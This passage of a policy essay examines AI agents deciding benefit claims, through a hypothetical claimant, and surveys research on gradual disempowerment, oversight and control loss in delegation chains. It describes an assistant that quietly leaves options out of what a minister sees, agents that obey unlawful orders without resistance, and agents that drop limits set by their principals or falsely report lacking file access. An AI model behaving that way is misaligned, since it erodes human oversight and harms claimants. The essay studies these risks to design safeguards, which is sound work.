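The argument is persuasive for the systems it was written about, which predict one defined thing from recorded data. It fits Barker's agents less well because the contractor instructs them in ordinary language and nobody has defined "reliably" mathematically. Their instructions therefore lack the extra precision that was supposed to satisfy the delegation rule. The due process argument also depends on evidence about errors, so an agency that automates before measuring the error rate cannot yet rely on it. Even if a court would permit a system, that does not mean an agency should use it, especially in Europe, where the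 duty to give reasons is stronger.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

Some philosophers also object to demands for explanation. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often hold machines to a standard that no official could meet, because human decisions are opaque too. People are poor at identifying what influenced them, and the reasons they give may be stories they believe afterwards. A judge can explain a decision by her aims and beliefs, for example that she thought the witness was lying and wanted to protect the child. The law does not require her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that explanations of algorithms should work at the same level, and need not describe a system's internal machinery.

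This objection is convincing against a demand to disclose a system's internal machinery, which the EU's 2025 credit ruling did not require either. It is less convincing against a demand that the stated reason be the real one. Officials sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones, but that does not make it acceptable to build a system that does so by design.

A tribunal can also question officials about the reasons they give. It can ask Barker's caseworker why the missing letter mattered, whether he knew about the waiting list, and whether he refused a similar claim last week. His answers commit him in later cases, and he may change his mind when he hears himself give them. A software agent can answer questions too, but its answers may not show how it decided.

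The other difference is scale. Suppose Barker's agency decides 100,000 claims a year with 200 caseworkers, who handle 500 each. A caseworker who mistakes a missing letter for a sign of mild illness puts 500 claims at risk, while the same mistake by the points sub-agent puts all 100,000 at risk. The sub-agent's mistake may also be harder to notice. When caseworkers differ, two claimants with the same illness get different answers and one of them complains, but when the same mistake is made on every claim, claimants have nobody to compare with.

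But repetition can also help an auditor, who can run Barker's file through the sub-agent with and without the letter, see the score change, and have the contractor fix the error for everyone. She could not do this with a caseworker, who would remember the file. Scale is therefore a good reason to test software more thoroughly than officials before it decides thousands of cases, but a weaker reason to demand a more detailed explanation of each decision.

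### Which results can anyone measure?

Both camps need results that someone can measure. Some appear within weeks, while others take years or never appear.

| Result | Compared with | How soon | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and cost | The agency's earlier figures | Weeks | Whether the decisions are right |
| Lost or misread documents | The original files | As soon as someone rereads a sample | Facts that never reached the file |
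| Refusals overturned on appeal | Tribunal rulings | Months or longer | People who never appeal |
| Predictions of a child's removal from home within two years | What happened | Two years | Whether removal was right |
| Whether Barker can work "reliably" | The judgment of experienced caseworkers | When they have reread the file | A settled right answer |

The measures available earliest make automation look good. An agency could report in the first month of automation that claims take two days instead of six weeks, long before any tribunal had heard an appeal.

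The Allegheny tool predicts child removal, which is itself an official decision. If officials remove children from poor families too readily, a tool that predicts those removals perfectly will score well and repeat the bias. Green would require agencies to show that the outcome they predict is a valid measure of what they care about, which is a stricter test than accuracy.

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose that 4,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims involve illnesses that come and go, and that the agents get half of these wrong, along with 800 of the rest. With 2,800 mistakes, they are 97.2 per cent accurate overall, which meets the white paper's target, but only 50 per cent accurate for claimants like Barker.

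An audit could find this if somebody designed it to. The auditor would draw a random sample of claims, including ones the agents approved, and ask caseworkers to decide them from the full files without seeing the agents' answers. A sample of 1,000 would measure an overall error rate of about 3 per cent to within roughly one percentage point. At forty minutes a file, the review would take 667 hours, or about four months' work for one person. The sample would contain around 40 claims involving fluctuating illnesses, with some 20 mistakes among them, and the pattern would be obvious to anyone who looked at that group. But if the group's error rate were 6 per cent, the auditor could expect only two or three mistakes in 40, too few to distinguish from chance. She would need to suspect a problem with that group beforehand and sample it more heavily.

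By the time an audit is finished, the agency has already refused people. This matters little for a reminder letter, or for a permit that the agency can issue a week late. But a disabled person who loses her income may fall into debt or lose her home before anyone rereads her file. Past failures show how hard that harm can be to repair. The case for proof before use is strongest where mistakes are serious and slow to appear. For low-stakes decisions that can be quickly reversed, launching on a small scale and auditing early seems reasonable, and the burden of Green's full procedure would outweigh its benefits.

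### When the right answer is in dispute

Audits work best when caseworkers who reread the same file agree, but they may disagree on claims like Barker's. If pairs of caseworkers agreed on 85 per cent of claims involving fluctuating illnesses, an agent that copied one caseworker exactly would score 85 per cent against the other, and no system could score 97 per cent against both.

The agency could ask three caseworkers and count the majority's answer as correct. This gives a stable score, but it measures only agreement with those three people. If the agency's staff have always read "reliably" too strictly, a system that reads it the same way will appear more accurate than a fairer one.

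Such disagreements are often about policy rather than the facts of a case. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to refuse a person who cannot work or to pay one who can. Green argues that officials need discretion because public policies contain ambiguous and conflicting goals, and that algorithms are poorly suited to such decisions. Ilves and colleagues propose that civil servants define the outcome measures that guide the agents. But whoever chooses the right answers for the test chooses how strictly the agency will apply the statute to thousands of claims, and may do so in a spreadsheet that no legislator sees. An agency that reports its accuracy on claims like Barker's should also publish who chose the right answers and how often those people disagreed with one another.

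## The view that power can shift to automated systems while every safeguard stays in place

Whoever decides which answers count as correct in an accuracy test is setting policy, although no statute gives them that power. People who hold the fifth view think policy is set this way throughout government. They object that the other four camps look for power in individual decisions and the people who sign them, when much of it lies elsewhere.

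Suppose Joan Barker's country adopts everything those camps ask for. Parliament authorises each hand-off, refusal letters give the real reasons, trained caseworkers can overrule the agents, and auditors publish the error rate. Ten years later, all these safeguards remain. But the minister now learns about the scheme from summaries written by software and chooses between options drafted by software. The agency has 20 caseworkers instead of 200, and few people outside it know enough to propose a different points table. The treasury depends much less on taxes from wages. Nobody has broken a rule, and each step saved money or shortened a queue. The safeguards still protect Barker's individual claim, but the public has lost much of its ability to change what the scheme does.

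### Why a state that needs fewer people may respond to them less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence a state explicitly, through voting and public consultation, and implicitly, because the state cannot run without their taxes, their work, their service as soldiers and officials, and their willingness to obey most laws without being forced to. On this account, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security services, and they can refuse an order or let him be overthrown.

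The closest real example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It has less need to tax its citizens and can keep power by sharing the money with the army and the elite. If AI systems came to do most of an economy's work, a government could similarly fund itself by taxing the profits from that work. Software could also take over much of its administration and policing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that services might improve and crime might fall. People would still vote, but the government would risk less by ignoring them.

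In this argument, governments would adopt the systems to keep up with rival states and cut costs, and because software does not form factions or challenge orders out of conviction. The argument does not require any AI system to seek power.

Redistribution could make the problem worse. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, most of the population would be in Barker's position, relying on a government that does not need their work.

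But Barker's position also suggests a weakness in the argument. The treasury does not depend on her now, and the statute still grants her a benefit. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic through decades of oil wealth, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. One can fairly reply that other people still do the state's work in all these cases, and that nobody has seen a state that could manage without them. But that also means nobody can test the claim directly. The mechanism is plausible, but the size and speed of its effect are unknown.

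Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy:

- Measure the loss of influence. For states, this could mean tracking how complex legislation becomes, how much AI does in courts, policymaking and policing, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.
- Limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets.
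- Strengthen people's influence, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep laws understandable, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- Study how whole societies of people and AI systems could go on serving people, a field that barely exists.

They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Measurement looks like the most practical remedy for a single agency. Barker's could report each year how many changes to its rules began with a claimant, a caseworker or a legislator, and how many with a draft written by software.

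### The emperor's brush

Power can also shift inside a single office, long before a state stops needing taxpayers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern. In the trap, a ruler keeps the right but loses the capacity to whoever prepares the ruler's papers.

One of Niu's examples is from Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. This left more reports and petitions than one man could handle, so a body of secretaries came to read them and attach a slip to each with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could use the vermilion brush, with which he approved the draft or wrote his own answer. But according to the official history of the dynasty, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. The secretaries therefore governed, although they had no power to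 issue orders. Approving a draft took one stroke of the brush, while refusing it required the emperor to go back through the papers, work out the matter and write a different reply.

An AI assistant could put Barker's minister in the same position. Suppose she asks the assistant how much it would cost to change how the points table treats fluctuating illnesses. The assistant searches 4,000 complaints and gives her the 20 that best match her question. Because she asked about costs, complaints from people who cannot get down the stairs rank low, and she never learns that they exist. The assistant then drafts two options that both keep the table, and marks one as recommended. The agency will adopt the recommended option if she does nothing by Friday.

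The minister reads both drafts carefully and signs the recommended one. She checked what she was given, so this is not automation bias. But a third option, dropping the table for these illnesses, never reached her, so she could not check it. Because she exercised judgment herself, the delegation depth is 0, and a limit on depth would miss the problem.

Niu suggests four countermeasures. The first is to record what a system found and left out, with a standard reason for each exclusion. In Barker's own case, the record would show that the records agent had dropped the physiotherapist's note. The second is to make approval take some effort by requiring an official to inspect the evidence or write down her reasons before a high-stakes decision goes through. The third is to give a separate team the power to block a system's release, and the team should be able to show that it has sometimes used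 that power. The fourth is to include an argument against every important draft and have the agency record how it settled the disagreement.

The record of exclusions seems the most useful of these, though to an auditor rather than to the minister. She used the assistant because she had no time to read 4,000 complaints, so she will not read a list of the 3,980 it left out. An auditor could search that list for patterns, such as a type of complaint that never reaches her.

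### Ten democracies with quiet records

The Ming example shows that the trap is possible but not how common it is, so Niu looks for signs of it in modern data. If digital administrations absorb failures before outsiders hear of them, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its services become more digital.

The data cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects AI failures from press reports and other public sources, lists any incident for a country in a given year. The predictor is the country's previous-year score on the UN's Online Service Index, which rates the range and sophistication of online public services. The model compares each country with itself in other years and allows for a steady trend over time.

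A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year. The main estimate is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so there is a real possibility that it is due to chance. A second model also gives a negative estimate, significant at the 5 per cent level, but it covers only six countries because it has to drop those that had an incident every year or never had one. The number of incidents per million people showed no clear relationship with the index.

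The measures also match the theory only loosely. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate readings. The incident database includes failures by companies, such as self-driving car crashes, and it is hard to see how better online tax forms would reduce press reports of those crashes. The analysis can serve only as a plausibility check, which is how Niu presents it.

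Even a much stronger result would have two possible explanations. Advanced administrations may catch errors early, or they may deflect complaints and delay bad news. Both would produce the same clean record, which Niu calls "observational equivalence". Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both involved highly digitised governments in which harm built up for a long time with little publicity. These cases show that a quiet record can hide serious harm, but not how often it does, because a quiet system that works well leaves no scandal to study.

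Suppose complaints to Barker's agency fall from 5,000 a year to 500 after an AI assistant takes over the helpline. The assistant may be correcting mistakes during the call, or it may be talking people out of appealing. The agency cannot tell which from the complaint figures, but an auditor could find out by rereading a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody complained about.

### Agents that never refuse an order

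Barker's minister has too little control over her own decisions, but AI agents could also give one person too much control. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law and AI, American legal scholars consider what would happen if agents that perfectly obeyed the president replaced large numbers of federal employees.

Today a president's orders pass through people who may resist them. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and those who go along with a crime may face prosecution under a later president. Some employees report abuses to outsiders, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the torture at Abu Ghraib. AI agents would have no career, conscience or fear of prison to make them hesitate, and their designers would build them to keep government secrets. They could also carry out an order across the country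 before a court could stop it, and act online without revealing that they worked for the government.

Suppose a later minister secretly orders the agency to refuse 20,000 valid claims before the end of the financial year. If 200 caseworkers handle the claims, he needs most of them to comply and all of them to keep quiet. Once AI agents have replaced the caseworkers, he needs only one engineer to change one instruction, and the refusal letters can go out that night.

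Control has not weakened at any point in this chain, because the agents do exactly what the minister wants and so track his reasons perfectly. The danger is that nobody else's reasons can affect the result, including those of the legislators who wrote the statute.

The two dangers need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. More faithful agents would help the minister who never saw the third option, but they would also make the unlawful order easier to carry out. Courts, legislators and auditors need their own access to the log of everything the agents did, because it is little use if only the man who gave the order reads it. Lawfare's contributors ask whether agencies could build agents that automatically comply with court orders or report certain abuses to Congress, but they leave both questions for research.

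They also accept that resistance from officials is not always good, since it can block a policy that people voted for. It is also unreliable, as Robodebt ran for years with human officials in charge. Automated systems will not necessarily obey every order either, because AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. But if those refusals are the main check, a private company decides which orders the government's agents will reject. The essay also lists attempts by the American government to coerce AI companies into removing such safeguards.

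### Higher trust and less sense of control

Citizens might notice, or at least feel, such a shift. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to descriptions of AI in public services. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an online panel, matched the sample to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

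Each participant read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and saw one of five versions of each, chosen at random. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three described the same benefits but added a problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control, both on scales from 1 to 7.

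| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, with benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, with dependence | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, with decisions hard to challenge | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, with opaque decisions | 2.7 | 5.4 |

As the second row shows, people who read only about the benefits trusted the government more but felt they had less control. The researchers had predicted the rise in trust but had made no prediction about control, so that result needs to be replicated. When a scenario mentioned one of the problems, about two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

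The results were less clear for welfare, the scenario closest to Barker's claim. There, the benefits alone did not produce a statistically clear loss of control, and trust fell clearly only when the system was opaque. But all three problems greatly increased the sense of lost control.

Some of the effect may come from the wording. The scenario with officials described delays and careless mistakes, while the AI scenarios described a better service, so the rise in trust may reflect the service more than the AI. One of the tax scenarios also said that "an anonymous machine" really made the important decisions, and participants then rated whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives.

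Wuttke and colleagues suggest that governments may face "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for AI and its costs to democratic control become apparent only later. Their experiment's results are consistent with this idea, but it did not observe change over time because it compared people who read different texts on the same day. It also measured feelings about imaginary systems, and people can feel more or less powerless than they are. Someone may feel powerless despite having a good right of appeal, and the public may feel no loss if the minister never sees the third option. Perceptions still matter because a government needs people to accept its decisions, but they don't establish who holds power.

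### Can a bureaucracy adopt AI and become more legitimate?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not weaken responsibility in government. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people treat software as if it could be responsible. In their view, ethics sinks result from how people design the technology and the organisation around it. Bureaucracies have always relied on procedures, hierarchies and files, which help officials act but cannot be held responsible. AI can have the same role, and could even make an agency more accountable by keeping fuller records and making its procedures more explicit.

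They set three conditions. The first is a clear and fair line of accountability to people who have both room to decide and something to lose. (A person with something to lose but no room to decide is in Elish's moral crumple zone.)

The second is that people can verify that the system works correctly without understanding its internal workings. If a program marks where two documents disagree, an official can read the documents to check whether the program is right.

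The third is that AI must not harm either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy here means carrying out the legislature's will faithfully and openly, and stewardship means keeping the state able to serve the public over the long term. Schmitz and Bryson think these purposes can conflict but rarely need to in practice, because most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve at one without getting worse at the other.

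The second condition is harder to meet than their example suggests. A caseworker can verify a summary of Barker's 38 documents only by reading all 38, which takes back much of the time the summary saves. The minister can confirm that both of her drafts are accurate and still not notice that a third option is missing. Verification works best when an output is much easier to check than to produce and leaves out nothing important.

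Schmitz and Bryson themselves raise the most serious problem with the third condition. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that stewardship depends on officials having different moral outlooks. Such officials correct and complement one another, and some question their instructions or report wrongdoing. If similar AI systems replaced them, the agency could lose this variety and become less able to resist extreme policies. An efficient bureaucracy can also serve a government that means harm, so Schmitz and Bryson suggest testing whether such a government could quickly turn the system against the public.

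This framework is a good answer to the Chancellor Trap, because an agency that wants to stay accountable can design its systems accordingly. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that governments under pressure to compete will stop wanting accountability. Much of the argument about obedient agents also still holds under the framework, but the test it suggests would at least expose that danger. At Barker's agency, a test team could simulate the order to refuse 20,000 valid claims. The team would count how many people had to agree before the letters went out, and check whether anyone outside the agency would learn of the order in time to stop it. If one engineer could carry out the order unnoticed, the system would fail the third condition, however accurate its ordinary decisions were.

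## Does control weaken as the chain of delegation grows?

A numerical limit on delegation depth makes sense only if control weakens as the number of hand-offs grows. Economists made this claim about human organisations long before anyone applied it to software. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock argued that orders change at every level of a hierarchy, because each subordinate has to interpret them and has aims of his own. Anthony Downs called this the leakage of authority in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) and concluded that people at the top have less control over an organisation as it grows. Both thought that information is distorted in the same way as it travels up, as when the assistant never showed the minister a third option.

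Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) gives a formula for how control weakens down a hierarchy, to explain why firms do not grow for ever. It defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. The rest, which is lost or altered at the hand-off, is control loss. If *a* is the same at every level, and each level works only from what the level above passed down, then *a*ⁿ of the original intention survives *n* hand-offs.

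Suppose the disability statute contains 100 equally important instructions and *a* is 0.95. The first hand-off preserves 95 of them, and the second preserves 95 per cent of those, or about 90. Joan Barker's claim passes through five hand-offs, so about 77 instructions reach the agent that awards her points. After ten hand-offs, about 60 would remain.

If someone compares each hand-off with the original and corrects four out of every five departures, the loss per hand-off falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

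| Hand-offs | Survives without a check | Survives with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Ten checked hand-offs preserve as much of the original intention as two unchecked ones. A limit of five hand-offs would allow an unchecked chain that keeps 77 per cent of the intention but forbid a checked chain of ten that keeps 90 per cent. So even if Williamson's formula is right, it supports checks at least as strongly as a limit on the number of hand-offs.

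The formula also fits awkwardly with delegation depth, which resets to zero whenever a person exercises judgment. In Williamson's model, control is also lost when people pass work on, and the count never resets. A caseworker halfway down the chain can restore what earlier hand-offs lost only if she goes back to the statute and the full file.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that losses are independent. This is partly true in an agency, where caseworkers misread different things but share targets and habits that bias them in the same direction. Agents built on the same model may be even less independent. If every agent misreads "reliably" in the same way, the damage happens once and does not grow with the chain. But a checking agent built on that model will probably miss the error too, so the second column of the table would overstate the benefit of a check.

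It also assumes that nobody corrects a loss of control further down the chain. But agencies have appeals and complaints, and Downs described superiors who bypass intermediate levels to find out what is happening below. Later economists showed that a tall hierarchy need not lose any control if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are watching. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulations of 3 to 11 levels to compare other remedies, including mentoring and a second hierarchy alongside the first. Software has an easier remedy, because an agent can reread the statute at every step if its designers give it access.

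The assumption that causes the most trouble in government is that there is a single, measurable intention. The benefit statute is supposed to support people who cannot work, exclude people who can, and do both quickly, and these aims may survive delegation at different rates. Questionnaires from 215 departments showed that control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with little loss, while control over how people did their work was barely consistent between levels. In software, it is easy to test whether a deadline survived a hand-off, but much harder to test whether the agent still understands "reliably" as Parliament did. A single percentage also would not show whether the lost instructions included the one Barker needs, on fluctuating illnesses.

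### Seventy clearances in Oakland

Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, applied similar arithmetic to a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. They counted 30 decision points and 70 separate clearances that the programme needed. *The EDA in Oakland*, a review of the book, explains that they blamed the programme's difficulties mainly on "the complexity of joint action". Many participants had to agree and then keep to their agreements.

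If each clearance has a 95 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, all 70 succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The calculation was meant to show how surprising it is that any federal programme works. But the result depends heavily on the assumed success rate. At 99 per cent per clearance, the programme succeeds about half the time, and at 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 93 per cent of the time.

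Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, objected that the multiplication leaves out what people do when they meet resistance. They try again, bundle several clearances into one negotiation, or use early agreements to make later ones easier to get. If each clearance has a 95 per cent chance of success and officials can seek it twice, with the second attempt independent of the first, the chance of getting all 70 rises from 3 per cent to 84 per cent. Alexander, in *Improbable Implementation*, later examined the evidence behind the assumed probabilities and how well the model fits implementation in general.

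Oakland is also an imperfect analogy for Barker's chain. At each clearance somebody can say no, so the arithmetic gives the probability that a programme goes ahead at all. Barker's agents never say no to one another. Her refusal went out on time, but it no longer reflected the statute.

### How teams of agents fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of AI agents working together into 14 kinds in their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the taxonomy covers 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks and groups the failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. An apparently earlier version, based on just over 200 runs, attributed 37 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That figure needs caution because *Maat*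 (2026) notes that the percentages have changed in the latest revision. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations, as the agency's and the contractor's agents might. It examined more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in fields such as law, customer service and contract negotiation. Most scenarios involved two to five agents, running on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Control loss in Williamson's sense often occurred when one agent delegated part of a task to another: the delegating agent dropped, narrowed or broadened a limit that its principal had set, such as a price ceiling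 or a requirement to seek approval.

In the whole collection, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent fetching a document again to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a file, the others accepted this and stopped trying. The "no correction" assumption is too pessimistic for a human agency, but it may be about right for agents that nobody has instructed to check.

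To learn whether longer chains fail more often, researchers have to compare different arrangements on the same tasks, not just classify failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each arrangement the same tools and computing budget. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and running computer commands.

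| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Error amplification in the run records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 53% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers simply joined together | 63% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 52% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 54% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 55% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra computing work came from coordination failures. It does not mean that the team made 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the rise in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) adds that the larger figure is an average over very different tasks, so it cannot be used in a formula for how errors multiply with each agent.

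The table also provides little evidence about depth. The separate agents worked side by side, so their poor result came from a lack of checking, not a long chain. The kind of task mattered most. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents could research different questions at once. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Barker's claim involves both kinds of work, since agents could gather her records in parallel but must finish before anyone awards points.

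*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examined a single hand-off in AI search, in which one agent delegates a question to another. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the question concerned events too recent for the delegating model to know about, delegation could make the answers much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tools itself. One recurring cause was that the delegating agent distorted the question when passing it on.

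### Measuring the loss at each hand-off

The closest test of Williamson's formula is an experiment in Zeng's *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026). Zeng wrote short briefs of twelve facts each, on topics such as a software upgrade or a delivery, and passed them through six agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the whole brief. After every hand-off, a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered twelve questions using only the message.

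When DeepSeek V4 Flash also passed on the messages, at least 97 per cent of the facts survived all six hand-offs. With a very small model in that role, between 61 and 82 per cent survived, depending on the format of the messages. The small model's results allow a direct comparison with the formula, taking the share that survived the first hand-off as *a*:

| Format of the message | Survived one hand-off | Formula predicts after six | Measured after six |
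| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| List of labels and values | 77% | 20% | 62% |
| Form with fixed fields | 80% | 26% | 75% |

The formula works well for prose but badly for the other two. The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the brief into a form, but later agents mostly copied the form unchanged. When most of the loss happens in the first conversion, cutting a chain from six hand-offs to three prevents very little of it.

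Faithful copying also passes on errors. In some chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third hand-off, and the wrong name reached the end in 83 to 100 per cent of those chains. The agents had nothing to check it against. The error did not noticeably affect the other eleven facts.

Barker's agents also summarise and interpret, though, and chains seem to do worst at these tasks. Zeng cites an experiment in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages, and suggests that the difference arose because those stages transformed the content. On average, each stage lost roughly a quarter of the remaining accuracy.

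Ao and colleagues also show mathematically that reviewing the same reports can reduce only part of the risk of a wrong decision. A review can reduce the risk that comes from using the information in the reports badly, but not the risk that would remain if that information were used as well as possible. To reduce the remaining risk, somebody has to obtain new information from the source. A reviewer who reads only the summary of Barker's file could catch a mistake in adding up her points, but not the missing note. The check that catches four departures in five is therefore realistic only if the checker opens the original documents.

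Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Agents who received a 300-character note from the games' designer nearly always won, so the limit left enough space for a useful note.

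All six models did worse as a chain of agents than as a single agent with full memory. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.6 with full memory and 4.1 in the chain over the last four rounds, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 2.5 and 1.9. For most of the models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score as a single agent had after four rounds.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm alone. When agents still received only a 300-character note, but its writer could read the complete record, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss on the ten games where each had lost most. A weaker model recovered 40 per cent. Most of the strong models' loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries.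 Telling the writers to include their evidence or revise the old note carefully made little difference.

Liu's chains kept improving up to the last round because each agent added some experience of its own, though they learned more slowly than a single agent. In Barker's chain, the statute is complete at the start, so later agents have much less to add and more information they could lose.

### Does any study vary depth alone?

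Zeng's study comes closest to testing the effect of a longer chain, since it keeps the facts and instructions the same and increases only the number of hand-offs, but it tests copying and involves no decisions. Liu separates the effect of repeated summaries from other causes, though in artificial games. Kim and colleagues vary how the team is arranged and, in a smaller test, the number of agents up to nine, which is not the same as chain length. None of these studies uses government casework.

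Three studies of long tasks vary the amount of work but involve no hand-offs between agents, so they do not show whether control weakens as delegation grows. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), pass rates fell from 93 per cent on single tasks to 74 per cent on chains of 20 dependent tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models damaged documents by an average of 25 per cent over 20 interactions. But most of the sixteen models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed at or near perfect accuracy through 64 steps of simple logic. If a chain of eight agents does more work than a chain of two, a worse result might be due to the extra work alone.

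There is good evidence that agents lose information at hand-offs, but the evidence for any particular limit on delegation is still weak. Access to the original documents appears to matter more than an agent's position in the chain.

### An experiment on benefit claims

A benefit agency could settle much of this by testing the system on invented claims. Researchers would write 200 pairs of files that differ in one fact. Under the agency's policy, the difference should change the result in half the pairs, such as when one claimant's illness is worse, and leave it unchanged in the rest, such as when one file has an extra specialist's letter that adds nothing new. Experienced caseworkers would confirm the right answers beforehand, which would take about 270 hours at forty minutes a file. The share of pairs that the system handles correctly would be a direct measure of tracking.

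To keep the amount of work constant, every claim would go through the same eight stages, from interpreting the policy to writing the letter. In the first condition, one agent would do all eight. In the others, chains of two, four or eight agents would divide them, and each chain would run in three versions: with agents that see only the previous message, with agents that can also open the policy and the full file, and with an independent checker who opens the file after every hand-off. The ten conditions would require 4,000 decisions, a small workload for software. A smaller run with officials in place of agents would show whether people lose any less.

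If Williamson's formula held, a chain of eight agents would preserve about 70 per cent of the intention over its seven hand-offs if each lost 5 per cent, and 93 per cent if each lost 1 per cent. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points or less, so researchers could easily distinguish the two results. If scores kept falling as the chain grew, even when every agent could open the originals, a cap on depth would be justified, and researchers could use the curve to estimate where to set it. If scores fell only for agents working from messages, the agency should require access to the originals rather than limit the chain's length. If nearly all the loss came at the first hand-off between agents, a cap of three or four would not prevent it.

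## Can a limit on delegation depth be enforced, and what does it contain?

An agency that wanted to cap the hand-offs in Joan Barker's claim at three would have to build the cap into the software that gives agents access to files and tools, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stop. Internet security has used a limit of this kind since the 1990s.

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends it a digital certificate, a signed file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. An authority can also authorise a second authority to vouch for websites, and the second can authorise a third. To limit this delegation, an authority's certificate can include a path-length limit, which is the number of further authorities that may follow it in the chain. An authority with a limit of zero can vouch for websites but cannot create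 another authority, because browsers reject a chain that exceeds the limit. It cannot raise its own limit, because any change to the certificate breaks the signature.

The limit can be enforced because browsers check it, so it doesn't depend on certificate authorities restraining themselves. But an authority with a limit of zero can still issue certificates to any number of impostors.

### A signed grant that shrinks

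*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines a similar limit for AI agents, called depth-bounded delegation. An agent with a bound of zero may not delegate, while an agent with a bound of one may pass its authority on once.

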